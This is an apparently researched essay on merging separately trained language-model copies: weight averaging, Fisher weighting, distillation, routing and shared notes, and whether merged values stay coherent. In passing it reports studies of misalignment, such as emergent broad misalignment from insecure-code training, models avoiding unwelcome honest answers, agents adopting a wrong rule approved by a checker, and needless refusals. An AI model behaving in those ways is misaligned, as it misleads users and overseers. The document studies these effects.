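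Two of the skills had conflicting conventions. Both required a choice between two answers, but one expected "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". Gilestro at first suspected that the collapse came when these conventions were combined. To test this, Gilestro reran the experiment twice, once with the conflicting pair in the first two generations and once with it in the last two. Accuracy under compulsory merging collapsed both times. When the conflict came early, accuracy dipped, recovered by the third generation and collapsed from the fifth. When it came late, accuracy collapsed from the fourth generation, before the lineages had encountered the conflicting pair.

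In Gilestro's interpretation, conflict determines how much damage each merge does, while something that increases over the generations determines when further training can no longer repair it. That something could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold, which rose together in every version of the experiment. But a collapse without the conflicting pair also counts against the claim that only conflict breaks merges, unless the four supposedly compatible skills had conflicts that nobody noticed.

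The adapter format offers another possible explanation. The exact average of two rank-16 corrections generally has a rank of 32, so a rank-16 adapter can only approximate it, and the small errors could build up over several generations. This would also help explain why merging with an ancestor did less harm. An ancestor shares all its conventions with its descendant, as Gilestro stresses, but it also has similar weights, and the experiment can't show which of these reduced the harm.

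The safest policy in this experiment was to test each merge against the unmerged copy and be willing to reject it. A developer who wants to merge the three caregivers' copies every few months could do the same, but would need a reliable test. A program could mark the answers for the skills Gilestro tested, but patience and fairness don't have answers that can be marked this way.

### Can a conflict stay hidden?

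A merged model may look sound only because of how the tester formats the prompts. When Zhu and colleagues used plain coding prompts from public tests, the coding and safety vectors again interacted more than the coding and mathematics vectors, by 6.9 points. The difference fell to 0.3 points when they put the same prompts into the instruction template used to train the copies, and was 12.5 points in a chat template that the copies had not trained on. Testing whether the merged models' code ran correctly didn't reliably detect the difference either.

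A follow-up, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), found that the familiar template hides the interaction without removing it. The template made each vector's own effect on the output about 13 times as large, while the interaction stayed roughly the same size, so the interaction almost disappeared as a share of the total.

But the interaction was a poor guide to whether a merge works. When Zhu removed it entirely from the internal activity of badly failed merges, performance did not recover. Among four merging methods tested on a small model, TIES had the most measured interaction and the best behaviour. Other measures, which track how far the merged model's internal activity has moved from what its parents' activity would predict, ranked the methods correctly in both that model and a larger one. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding about internal states.

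A merged model's ordinary behaviour can also fail to reflect what the model contains. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 7B with its mathematics or coding version. On most benchmarks, the merged models scored between their two parents or below both. Yet simple classifiers could often extract more information about word and sentence structure from the merged models' last layer than from either parent's. Even for these two kinds of information, the amount extracted correlated only weakly with benchmark scores (0.14 to 0.33). Information about grammar is very different from a suppressed value, but the result gives reason not to infer a merged model's internal state from its test scores.

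Contradictory training data within a single model gives a more direct example of concealed conflict. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped some of people's choices between two answers, then trained reward models on the results. Swapping 16% of the choices for one model and 33% for another halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, but the share of pairs ranked correctly did not fall as much. A tester who counted only correct rankings would have missed much of the weakening. With half the choices swapped, the data contained no consistent preference, and the model tended to score longer answers higher.

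The inconsistent caregiver gives a copy much the same training, which might teach it only weak preferences or teach it to respond to something irrelevant, such as the length of its apologies.

These results suggest testing a merged model in several formats, including plain prompts unlike its training data. The training formats also need testing, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when prompts resembled the training examples.

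### From answer formats to values

Most of this evidence concerns labels, sorting directions and answer formats, which are arbitrary. There is no intermediate answer between "yes" and "1", and an exact-match test marks every mixture of the two as wrong. Values often do allow intermediate answers. A copy that would report every broken rule and a copy that would ignore minor violations might both give some probability to speaking privately to the offender. In the odds calculation at the start of this section, the third answer, which both copies rated unlikely, became the most probable. Such an answer is a mistake for an image label but might be a reasonable compromise in a moral dispute.

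Opposing dispositions don't always ruin a merge. When Ma and colleagues merged a chat model with an uncensored copy, the merged models became more harmful only gradually as the uncensored copy's share rose. Rame and colleagues also obtained a range of compromises, though their rewards usually favoured different qualities in an answer, not directly opposite ones.

The closest evidence on copies that learned opposite judgments comes from federated learning, in which copies train on different users' data and a server repeatedly averages their weights. *Vision Paper* (2026) argues that when users rank the same two answers in opposite orders, their copies' updates can point in opposite directions and the averaged model will suit nobody well. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tested such a case with reward models, and the averaged model predicted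 users' preferences no better than chance.

However, the users agreed about what distinguished the answers, even though they disagreed about which was better, and the averaged model kept this distinction. After a few more training steps on one user's choices, it predicted that user's choices better than a model trained centrally on data from the user's whole group. When one group was larger than the other, the averaged model's predictions matched the majority's preferences, and a few steps were no longer enough to adapt it to the minority.

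If the same happened with the strict and permissive caregivers, the merged learner would recognize the difference between enforcing a rule and letting a breach pass, but would favor neither. Very little further training could then make it lean either way. If two of the three caregivers were strict, the permissive one's lessons would be much harder to recover.

The contradiction may also be only partial. The logical limit applies only when the copies give different answers to the same prompt, and two caregivers rarely present a child with identical situations. If one copy learned to report breaches in the classroom and the other learned to overlook them at home, a single model could in principle do both, as long as each habit had stayed tied to its setting. Zhou and Rodolà's results with misaligned copies suggest that habits often spread beyond the setting where a copy learned them, in which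 case the two lessons would conflict.

None of these studies trained copies of a chat model on opposite verdicts about the same moral cases and then merged them. Such an experiment could include some cases with a sensible compromise and some without, to show whether the merged model finds the compromise when there is one and what it does otherwise.

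## Would pooling experience work better than averaging weights?

A plain average gives each copy's conclusion the same weight, whether it is based on a hundred incidents or one. The ideal would be a single learner that had all the copies' experience and weighed each lesson by the evidence for it. If the copies learned as perfect statisticians would, a developer could work out what that learner would believe without repeating any of the training.

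### The Bayesian rule

In Bayesian statistics, a learner's beliefs about an unknown quantity θ form a probability distribution. The *prior* is this distribution before some experience, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. Suppose N copies start with the same prior p(θ) and then have independent experiences D₁ to Dₙ. A learner with all of that experience would have the posterior

p(θ | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ p(θ | D₁) · … · p(θ | Dₙ) / p(θ)^(N − 1)

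Each copy's posterior includes the shared prior, so multiplying the posteriors of N copies counts the prior N times. Dividing the product by the prior N − 1 times leaves the prior counted once.

The rule is simple for bell curves. Each has a mean m and a precision P, which is one divided by the variance and measures how certain the learner is. For two copies,

pooled precision = P_A + P_B − P₀

pooled mean = (P_A·m_A + P_B·m_B − P₀·m₀) / pooled precision

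Suppose θ is how much better things turn out, on average, when the learner admits a mistake instead of hiding it. The prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and each incident adds 1 to the precision. Copy A has been through 99 incidents and has a mean of 1 and a precision of 100. Copy B has been through one incident and has a mean of 0 and a precision of 2. The pooled mean is

(100 × 1 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 0) / (100 + 2 − 1) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

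The plain average is 0.5, so B's single incident cancels half of what A learned from 99.

Dividing out the extra prior hardly matters here, since leaving it in gives 0.98. It matters more when many copies have each learned a little. Suppose ten copies each go through one incident with a result of 1. Each ends with a mean of 0.5 and a precision of 2, because the incident and the prior have equal weight. Averaging the ten means gives 0.5, and adding the ten changes gives 5. The correct answer is 10/11, or 0.91, because ten incidents together are much stronger evidence than one.

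### Fisher-weighted merging

A neural network's weights don't come with precisions, but a developer can estimate them. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, looked for the one set of weights that is most probable under all the copies' posteriors. As Crisostomi explains, the method approximates each posterior with a bell curve around the copy's final weights. Its precision for each weight is the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the copy's predictions respond to a small change in that weight. The merged value of each weight is then

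merged weight = (F_A·θ_A + F_B·θ_B + …) / (F_A + F_B + …)

Plain averaging is the special case in which every weight in every copy has the same precision, as *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) points out.

In the example with copies A and B, precisions of 100 and 2 give 0.98, which is nearly right. But with the ten copies, the method gives 0.5, because a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages. Yuan and colleagues identify a related problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning. When only one agent has changed a weight, the others usually still have some Fisher information for it, which reflects the base model's confidence in the old value. Averaging in their old values dilutes the change. In Bayesian terms, this counts the prior several times. RAM avoids the problem by averaging only the agents that changed the weight.

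The estimates are also rough. The method ignores interactions between weights, and the Fisher information describes each copy only near its own weights, so Matena and Raffel merged only models with the same starting weights. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher information with a running average of squared gradients that the training software already keeps. On eight datasets, merging with this substitute did considerably better than merging with the Fisher information. If a rougher estimate of precision works better, the Bayesian argument probably explains only part of the method's success.

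High precision also doesn't make a lesson right. A copy raised by a caregiver who punished every breach in the same way would have high precision, and Fisher weighting would favour it over a copy that had learned a better lesson from mixed evidence.

### Why the ideal is not a single learner

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in, but the result of ordinary training depends on the order. Suppose a learner starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new result. It ends at 0.25 if the results are 1 and then 0, and at 0.5 if they are 0 and then 1. A Bayesian learner with the prior used above would end at 1/3 in either case.

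Shuffling the pooled experience reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The BERT copies that Juneja and colleagues studied trained on the same examples, but differences in the order of the examples and in the starting values of one small layer were enough to make the copies learn different rules. So "the learner that had all the experience" could be any of many learners. For example, a learner that met both the strict caregiver and the permissive one might treat the behavior of whichever it met second as the exception.

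A copy's behavior also affects what evidence it gets. A copy that has learned to hide its mistakes, for example, seldom finds out how people react to a confession. The pooling rule also assumes that every copy has evidence about the same quantity. It can combine reports of how one caregiver reacts to a broken rule, but it can't determine which caregiver's reaction the learner should adopt as its own standard.

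### Training one model on everything

Joint training is the most direct approximation of the ideal. In the test with activation oracles, it produced an ability that no merge recovered, but it doesn't always do better than merging. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on three qualities that are close to dispositions: helpfulness, honesty (here, not making things up) and harmlessness.

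They trained two chat models on ten sets of answer pairs, each pair with a better and a worse answer. For the merges, they trained five copies of each model, one for each of the three qualities and two for combinations of qualities. For joint training, they pooled all the data and tried three ways of choosing the mixture, the best of which filtered out conflicting examples. The table shows the average percentage gain over the original model across the three qualities. RESM, their own method, is a version of TSV-Merge that reweights each copy's patterns and varies how many it keeps in each layer.

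| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Plain average | +7.39% | +0.04% |
| TSV-Merge | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

Plain averaging lost to the best mixture on both models. Of the 13 merging methods tested, only TSV-Merge and RESM beat it on both.

RESM's lead on Llama also depends heavily on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. The harmlessness score combines OR-Bench with Salad-Bench, which tests safety. The OR-Bench score rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while the Salad-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. If Salad-Bench had been the only harmlessness test, RESM's lead over the best mixture would have been 0.4 points instead of 4.8.

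Joint training produced more honest models than merging on Mistral, but merging did better on Llama. On Mistral, training a copy for honesty raised its honesty score from 62.2 to 65.2 but lowered its harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4, and training for harmlessness lowered honesty to 59.0. All 13 merges scored below the original model on honesty, at 56.1 to 61.8, while the three models trained on data mixtures stayed at about 62. On Llama, most merges improved honesty more than helpfulness, and RESM reached an honesty score of 58.2, compared with 55.6 for the best mixture.

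An earlier study in six languages with the same title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), also found that merging generally balanced safety and performance better than mixing data did, though not with every merging algorithm.

### Averaging often

A developer can also average the copies many times during training, as Ghari and colleagues did with copies trained on different rewards. *Federated averaging* does this with copies on many users' devices. Each copy trains briefly, then a server averages them and sends out the new model. Later versions are designed to allow more training between averages. FedProx, for example, penalizes each copy for moving away from the server's model.

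Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, combined frequent merging with some shared experience. When they merged a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist without shared experience, giving the coding specialist more weight cut accuracy on a mathematics test from about 85% to below 50%. Specialists merged well over a wide range of mixing weights when 70% of their training data came from their own subject and 30% from the other.

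Their method works in rounds:

1. Train each copy on a mixture that leans towards its own subject. (In the first round, each trains on its own subject alone.)
2. Test many ways of merging the copies.
3. Restart every copy from the merge with the best average score, and use the test results to adjust each copy's data mixture for the next round.

This gave the best average score for both base models in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues also reused the recipe on a smaller model, with the same amount of training for every method. The smaller model scored 37.5 with this recipe, compared with 34.1 with an even merge and 33.4 with training on an even mixture of the data.

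One of their experiments concerns a habit rather than a subject. They trained one copy to reason at length before answering and another to answer directly, and wanted a merged model that did whichever the prompt requested. Instead, the merged model tended to write answers of similar length whatever the prompt requested. When each copy had some practice in both modes, the merged model could switch. Similarly, training with only one caregiver doesn't teach a copy to tell caregivers apart. Spending 30% of its time with the other two might teach it that, but it would also make its upbringing less distinct.

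Merging frequently isn't enough to make it safe. In Gilestro's experiment, lineages collapsed when they were forced to merge with another lineage in every generation. But each lineage merged with only one partner at a time, and they never all restarted from a common model. Kim and colleagues tested only training on example answers, so their results may not hold for reinforcement learning.

### How laboratories combine their specialists

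Companies face the same problem with skills, because they often train separate specialists and then want to release one model. Some merge the specialists' weights. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers through their screens. Its developers started from one fine-tuned model and ran separate reinforcement learning for web browsing, information seeking, games and other settings. They then interpolated the weights to avoid the cost of training on everything together, and report that the merged model kept each specialist's performance. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar agent, made by merging specialists in locating screen elements, using websites and using phones. The TIES merging method lost less performance than linear merging, but the agent's developers acknowledge that the merged model may do worse than the specialists on some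 tasks.

During 2026, several developers reported using *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* instead. The student model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that subject, the teacher, rates it word by word. If the student gives a possible next word v probability p(v) and the teacher gives it q(v), training reduces

Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

The student's loss is large when it gives high probability to words that a teacher gives low probability. Because the student writes the text, it gets feedback on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get by copying the teachers' answers.

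*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then distilling them into one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) with seven. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones, explains that its developers distilled four specialists because joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile competing updates, and training on one subject after another can make the result depend on the order.

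Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, compared the methods directly. They started with a model that scored 70.1 on average and trained six specialists, which averaged 73.7 on their own subjects. The table shows how much of this 3.6-point gain each method recovered in a single model.

| Method | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
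| Averaging weights | 24.1% |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 30.0% |
| TIES | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8% |
| Full recipe of Liang and colleagues | 97.0% |

Basic distillation did worse than TIES, so the result depends on how the distillation is done. In the full recipe, the student begins as the average of the original model and all six specialists, which brings its next-word predictions closer to each teacher's. It then trains mainly on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the original model doesn't. Every teacher gets equal weight, and a frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher to limit forgetting. So averaging was useful as a starting point for further training. Liang and colleagues chose specialists that had moved far from their shared starting point, and they note that merging does much better when specialists stay close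 to it.

Of the six specialties, instruction following was the closest to a general habit. Averaging recovered a third of that specialist's gain, and the full recipe recovered 97%. But the recipe assigns each prompt to one teacher by subject, so teachers never conflict on the same prompt. A prompt about a broken toy has no subject label to decide between the strict and permissive caregivers' copies, so either could teach it.

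One teacher can also dominate without a larger share of the prompts. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that feedback from an instruction-following teacher varied several times as much as feedback from a mathematics teacher, and so controlled most of the student's learning. With basic distillation, the student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Most of the improvement over basic distillation came from weakening the instruction-following feedback. An erratic caregiver's copy might dominate a student in the same way.

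### Using behaviour to choose the weights

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, combined merging with distillation for agents that arrive one at a time. They give each weight its own *gate*, g, between 0 and 1:

merged weight = old weight + g · (new agent's weight − old weight)

The merged agent attempts tasks, and training adjusts only the gates. On the new task, training adjusts them to make the merged agent behave like the newly added agent. On earlier tasks, training limits how far its behaviour may drift from the previous merged agent's. Where these goals conflict, the gates change more slowly.

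Li and colleagues merged four agents based on Qwen2.5 7B, one each for online shopping, tool use, information search and simulated household tasks. The BACAM merge succeeded 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the best other merge and 19.8% for plain averaging. The four original agents averaged 64.4% on their own tasks. The gaps between BACAM and the other merges were widest in shopping, where BACAM reached 77.2% and the best other merge 39.4%, and in tool use, where BACAM reached 38% and no other merge exceeded 2%. BACAM's average fell to 44.0% when it used one practice episode per task instead of 20.

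The final average ranged from 56.0% to 62.8% depending on the order in which the agents arrived. Shopping success varied by 20.4 points between orders, and search by 1.7. A learner that absorbed the caregivers' copies one after another could therefore turn out differently depending on which came first. BACAM also protects earlier behaviour only on the tasks it practises, so if warmth showed mainly in ordinary conversation, nothing in the method would stop it from fading. Li and colleagues measured only task success, not traits such as warmth.

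### Keeping the copies separate

Routing avoids interference by leaving every copy intact. On Gilestro's hard tasks, it beat averaging by 0.09 with one base model and by 0.16 with a second, SmolLM2 (0.33 against 0.17). But on easy tasks, averaging the 7-billion-weight copies worked as well as routing because the base model could already do most of what the tasks required. Gilestro concludes that routing helps when averaging would dilute a valuable specialist skill.

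Routing each question to one of the copies also keeps their dispositions intact, but it doesn't produce a single learner. A user might get the strict copy's answer about one broken rule and the permissive copy's answer about the next. The router would have to decide which copy's training applies to each situation, which is much of what the developer wanted the merged learner to know. The copies also wouldn't learn anything from each other.

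### Sharing notes instead of weights

Copies can also pool their experience by writing it down, as people do. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave language models with fixed weights a shared store of rules in plain language. After each conversation with a simulated bank customer, the agent wrote a rule for handling a particular kind of situation. Later agents could search the store. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times.

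Without the store, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With the store, it reached 10.3% when the feedback covered only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when the feedback also included the correct actions after a failure. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%.

The notes also worked across models. Mistral reached 28.9% with Claude's notes, and Claude reached 31.4% with Mistral's. Weight averaging can't combine these two models because they don't share a base. Mistral was much weaker, but its notes still helped Claude because the two models had solved different tasks.

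The lessons seem to have helped only with the tasks they came from. Agents trying a task for the first time did no better with the store than without it, even though it often held rules from most of the other tasks. The gains came on later attempts at the same task. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

When several copies write at once, their notes can conflict. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting agents work in parallel but update their shared notes one at a time. Up to four agents start with the same notes and practise different tasks without seeing one another's work. A separate agent checks the results. Then each agent that practised takes a turn adding what it learned to the latest version of the notes, correcting or qualifying older entries that conflict with its experience.

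This raised the average score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from 72.0% to 79.0%, and the share of tasks completed from 37.8% to 42.7%. On a second test, Agents' Last Exam, the average score rose only from 83.8% to 84.8%. The practice targeted the test tasks, so the gains don't show how well the notes would help with other work. The study also didn't compare one-at-a-time updates with simultaneous ones, or compare different orders of writing.

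Bad lessons can persist in writing too. In some form-filling tasks, agents wrote down a rule that a marker for missing data counts as a valid answer. The checking agent had approved the work, so later agents followed the rule instead of looking for the missing information.

Notes don't change the model's trained dispositions, but they can still change how it behaves. In Sun and colleagues' interviews, a written description of a personality worked better than any merge of trained copies. Notes from three upbringings could also keep context that averaging would lose, for example that one caregiver punished confessions and another rewarded them. But a note helps only when the agent retrieves it, and a habit such as patience has to work even when the agent doesn't look anything up.

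### Checking what the learner absorbs

Richard Sutton has warned that material from a returning copy could corrupt the learner that absorbs it, so it matters whether anyone can inspect that material first. Pooling experience and averaging weights differ greatly in how easily they allow this.

| Route | What people can inspect beforehand | Evidence on dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | All the pooled examples | Scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness |
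| Frequent averaging | The copies' behaviour in tests, and their data if these are not private | Switching between long and direct answers |
| Distillation | The prompts, the student's answers and the teachers' behaviour in tests | Instruction following |
| Routing | Each copy's behaviour in tests | None beyond task scores |
| Shared notes | Every rule, in plain language | None beyond task scores |

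Federated learning is often used to keep data private, so nobody running the central server can read the data a copy was trained on. In distillation, people can read what the student writes, but the teacher's feedback consists of probabilities, and a preference that shifts them only slightly across thousands of words would be hard to notice.

Reviewers can't always predict what a model will learn from material they can read. A reviewer could see that the examples in Betley and colleagues' training data contained insecure code without foreseeing that the model would go on to praise the enslavement of humans. Notes are easier to check than training examples because each one states the lesson itself. A developer can also delete a bad note without retraining anything, while removing a bad lesson from merged weights is much harder.

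No published study seems to have put the same copies through all five routes and then measured a character trait. A developer raising three copies could postpone the choice of route by recording everything that happened to them, including which caregiver was present and the order of events. The developer could later use those records to train one model jointly, write notes or try several orders, but could not reconstruct the records from the finished weights alone.

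## Could separately raised copies be folded into one coherent value system?

A merged model can have no loss barrier, good task scores and reliable refusals, and still have incoherent values. Coherence can mean several things here, and evidence of one kind is weak evidence of the others.

*Consistent behaviour* means acting alike in situations that are alike in the ways that matter. A learner that admits to breaking a cup but hides a broken plate is inconsistent. *Acyclic preferences* never run in a circle, as they would if a learner put honesty before kindness, kindness before obedience, and obedience before honesty. *Reflective stability* means that the learner would keep its values after thinking them through and learning the relevant facts. A learner that always puts obedience first has consistent behaviour and acyclic preferences, but it might drop that priority once it saw what its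 orders had led to.

Coherence matters partly because people need to predict what a model will do. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in another. Beckmann and Butlin also discuss the view that an entity must have at least minimally coherent desires or values to have interests that can be harmed.

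*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that many decision theorists allow a rational agent to leave some options unranked, as long as it could fill the gaps without contradiction. By this standard, a merged model would not be irrational for having no settled view on whether honesty outranks kindness. The paper also argues that coherence alone reveals little about which goals an agent has, since bad values can be coherent too.

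### Which kinds of coherence have researchers measured?

Most of the research is about preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a set of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The paper calls a model's preferences coherent if they are complete (the model can compare any two outcomes, with ties allowed) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Each outcome can then be given a number, its *utility*, so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

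Mazeika and colleagues tested for cycles by sampling sets of three outcomes. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. The rate was below 1% for the largest models.

These were only stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. Cycles again became rarer as models became more capable. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, so fairly orderly preferences can include one that most developers wouldn't want.

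Tests with small variations give less favourable results. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, seven in all. If a model prefers a good outcome to some alternative, it should normally also prefer an even better version of that outcome to the same alternative. The researchers compared every version with 30 other statements and counted how often the model's preference never fell as the outcome improved. The table shows the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

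| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size were more consistent when given time to reason, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Still, these models were much less orderly than expected from their low rate of cycles.

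Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and each model was tested at six levels of severity, with each pair presented in both orders. In 36 of the 60 sets of answers, a single ranking agreed with the model's majority choice on every pair. The model followed such a ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight sets. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least serious.

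When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of those from the separate sets, so averaging had created an order that they had not followed in any single set. Mazeika and colleagues pooled answers over both presentation orders, so some of the coherence they found may also come from pooling. Wasson and colleagues read the models' choices from the first word of the answer, before any reasoning, which probably makes the models look less stable than they would be in normal use.

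Even a single model may contain several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should hit, using 50 characters from a set of traffic dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Such patterns occurred too often to be explained by random noise around one ranking. A mixture of rankings, in which the model follows one of them each time, often predicted the answers better. GPT-OSS needed the equivalent of about four rankings, and Gemma 4 31B needed one.

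Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb the conflicting values of the millions of people whose writing they train on, and call the result a "parliament of thoughts". But it took nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people. That question doesn't involve values, so some of the extra rankings must reflect confusion rather than moral disagreement. Either way, the base model may lack a single set of values before anyone copies it.

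There is less evidence on consistent behaviour. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) compared models' moral choices in two formats. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that respected sanctity from six options, but often agreed with such an action when it was the only one offered. Llama 3 70B showed the opposite pattern for actions that respected authority. Reflective stability is harder to test, because it concerns what a model would endorse, and models describe themselves poorly. Reasoning made the models in Ajayi and colleagues' study more consistent, but the study didn't test whether the models would endorse the values they reached.

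No published study seems to have counted preference cycles in a merged model. Zhou and Rodolà came closest to testing for consistent behaviour, using matched questions. When they used merging to dilute the copy trained on bad medical advice, it kept more of its narrow harm than of its broad misalignment, so its behaviour became less uniform across topics.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, use the word "consistency" for a property of the training data. Their method scores each pair of answers by how far several reward models agree on which is better. It trains the copies only on pairs with high agreement and then merges them. Suppose one answer is better by 1 point for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. The agreement score is

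(1 + 0.5) / (√(1² + 0.5²) · √2) ≈ 0.95

If the answer is instead worse by 0.5 for harmlessness, the score is 0.32. A cut-off of 0.71 keeps only pairs on which both reward models prefer the same answer. Xu and colleagues report better compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness than earlier methods. But a strict filter also removes every example of what to do when the two conflict, so a model trained on the remaining pairs has little chance to learn which value should come first.

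A direct test would require few resources. A developer could ask the parents and the merged model to choose between the same pairs of options, presenting each pair in both orders. The developer could then compare the number of preference cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A) without first pooling the answers.

### How consistent copies can produce a cycle

Suppose the copies raised by the three caregivers have each learned a clear ranking of honesty, kindness and obedience. The copy raised by the inconsistent caregiver, for example, has learned to keep the peace by pleasing people first, obeying second and telling the truth last.

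| Caregiver | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Obedience | Honesty | Kindness |
| Permissive | Honesty | Kindness | Obedience |
| Inconsistent | Kindness | Obedience | Honesty |

If the three copies voted, honesty would beat kindness by two to one, kindness would beat obedience by two to one, and obedience would beat honesty by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each copy's ranking is consistent. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century and to Condorcet, who later formalized it. If three copies ranked these values at random, they would produce a cycle only once in 18 times, though the risk grows with the number of values.

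Averaging weights doesn't count votes. For copies that have stayed close to the base model, it roughly averages the scores behind their probabilities, and this can prevent a cycle. Suppose that copy i gives each value x a score uᵢ(x), and that the strength of its preference for x over y is the difference between their scores. With ū as the average score, the average of the three copies' preferences is

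⅓ · Σ [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] = ū(x) − ū(y)

This is again a difference between two scores, and a single set of scores can't produce circular preferences. For example, suppose each copy prefers each value to the next in its ranking by odds of 9 to 1, and its first value to its last by 81 to 1. The merged odds of honesty over kindness are the cube root of 9 × 9 × 1/81, which is 1. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the three values tie.

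The result is different if the copies are equally sure about every comparison. If each chooses its higher-ranked value 90% of the time, the merged odds of honesty over kindness are the cube root of 9 × 9 × 1/9, or about 2.1, so the merged model chooses honesty 68% of the time. It also chooses kindness over obedience and obedience over honesty, each 68% of the time, so averaging three consistent rankings has produced a cycle.

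It isn't clear which case real copies would resemble more. Training that rewards one correct answer to every question may well make a copy about equally sure of everything. Chawla and colleagues' finding also counts against the favourable case, which requires each copy's choices to come from a single set of scores.

### Adding up values

Economists have studied a more careful way to combine values. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered people who choose between gambles by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The theorem assumes that the group also chooses in this way, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group respects unanimity, so that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a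 weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose the strict copy's utilities are 10 for reporting a small breach, 6 for speaking privately to the offender and 0 for ignoring it. The permissive copy's utilities for the same actions are 0, 7 and 10. Adding the two sets with equal weights gives 10, 13 and 10, so the merged learner speaks privately to the offender.

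However, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight to give each copy's utilities, and utilities have no natural scale. Doubling all the strict copy's utilities wouldn't change its own choices, but the totals would become 20, 19 and 10, so the merged learner would report the breach. A similar problem arises in merging model weights when one copy's training has changed them much more than another's.

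### When the copies' beliefs differ too

Copies trained differently would also assign different probabilities to the same events. *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) showed that when probabilities differ as well as values, a weighted sum of individuals' utilities generally can't be coherent and also preserve every preference they all share.

Suppose a friend has cheated on a test, and the learner must decide whether to tell the teacher. For the strict copy, the outcome is worth +1 if the teacher punishes the friend and −1 if the teacher lets the friend off. For the permissive copy, these values are reversed. Staying silent is worth 0 to both. The strict copy assigns punishment a probability of 90%, and the permissive copy assigns it 10%. Telling the teacher is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to each, so both would do it, for opposite reasons.

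Averaging both the values and the beliefs gives a 50% chance of punishment and a value of 0 for each outcome, so telling the teacher is also worth 0. If telling takes any effort, the merged learner stays silent, even though both copies would have told the teacher.

Other weights don't easily solve the problem. Let w be the strict copy's share of the merged values, and p the merged probability of punishment. Telling the teacher is then worth

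(2w − 1)(2p − 1)

This is positive only if w and p are both above one half or both below it. The merged learner must therefore give more weight to the same copy on both values and beliefs if it is to respect the copies' agreement.

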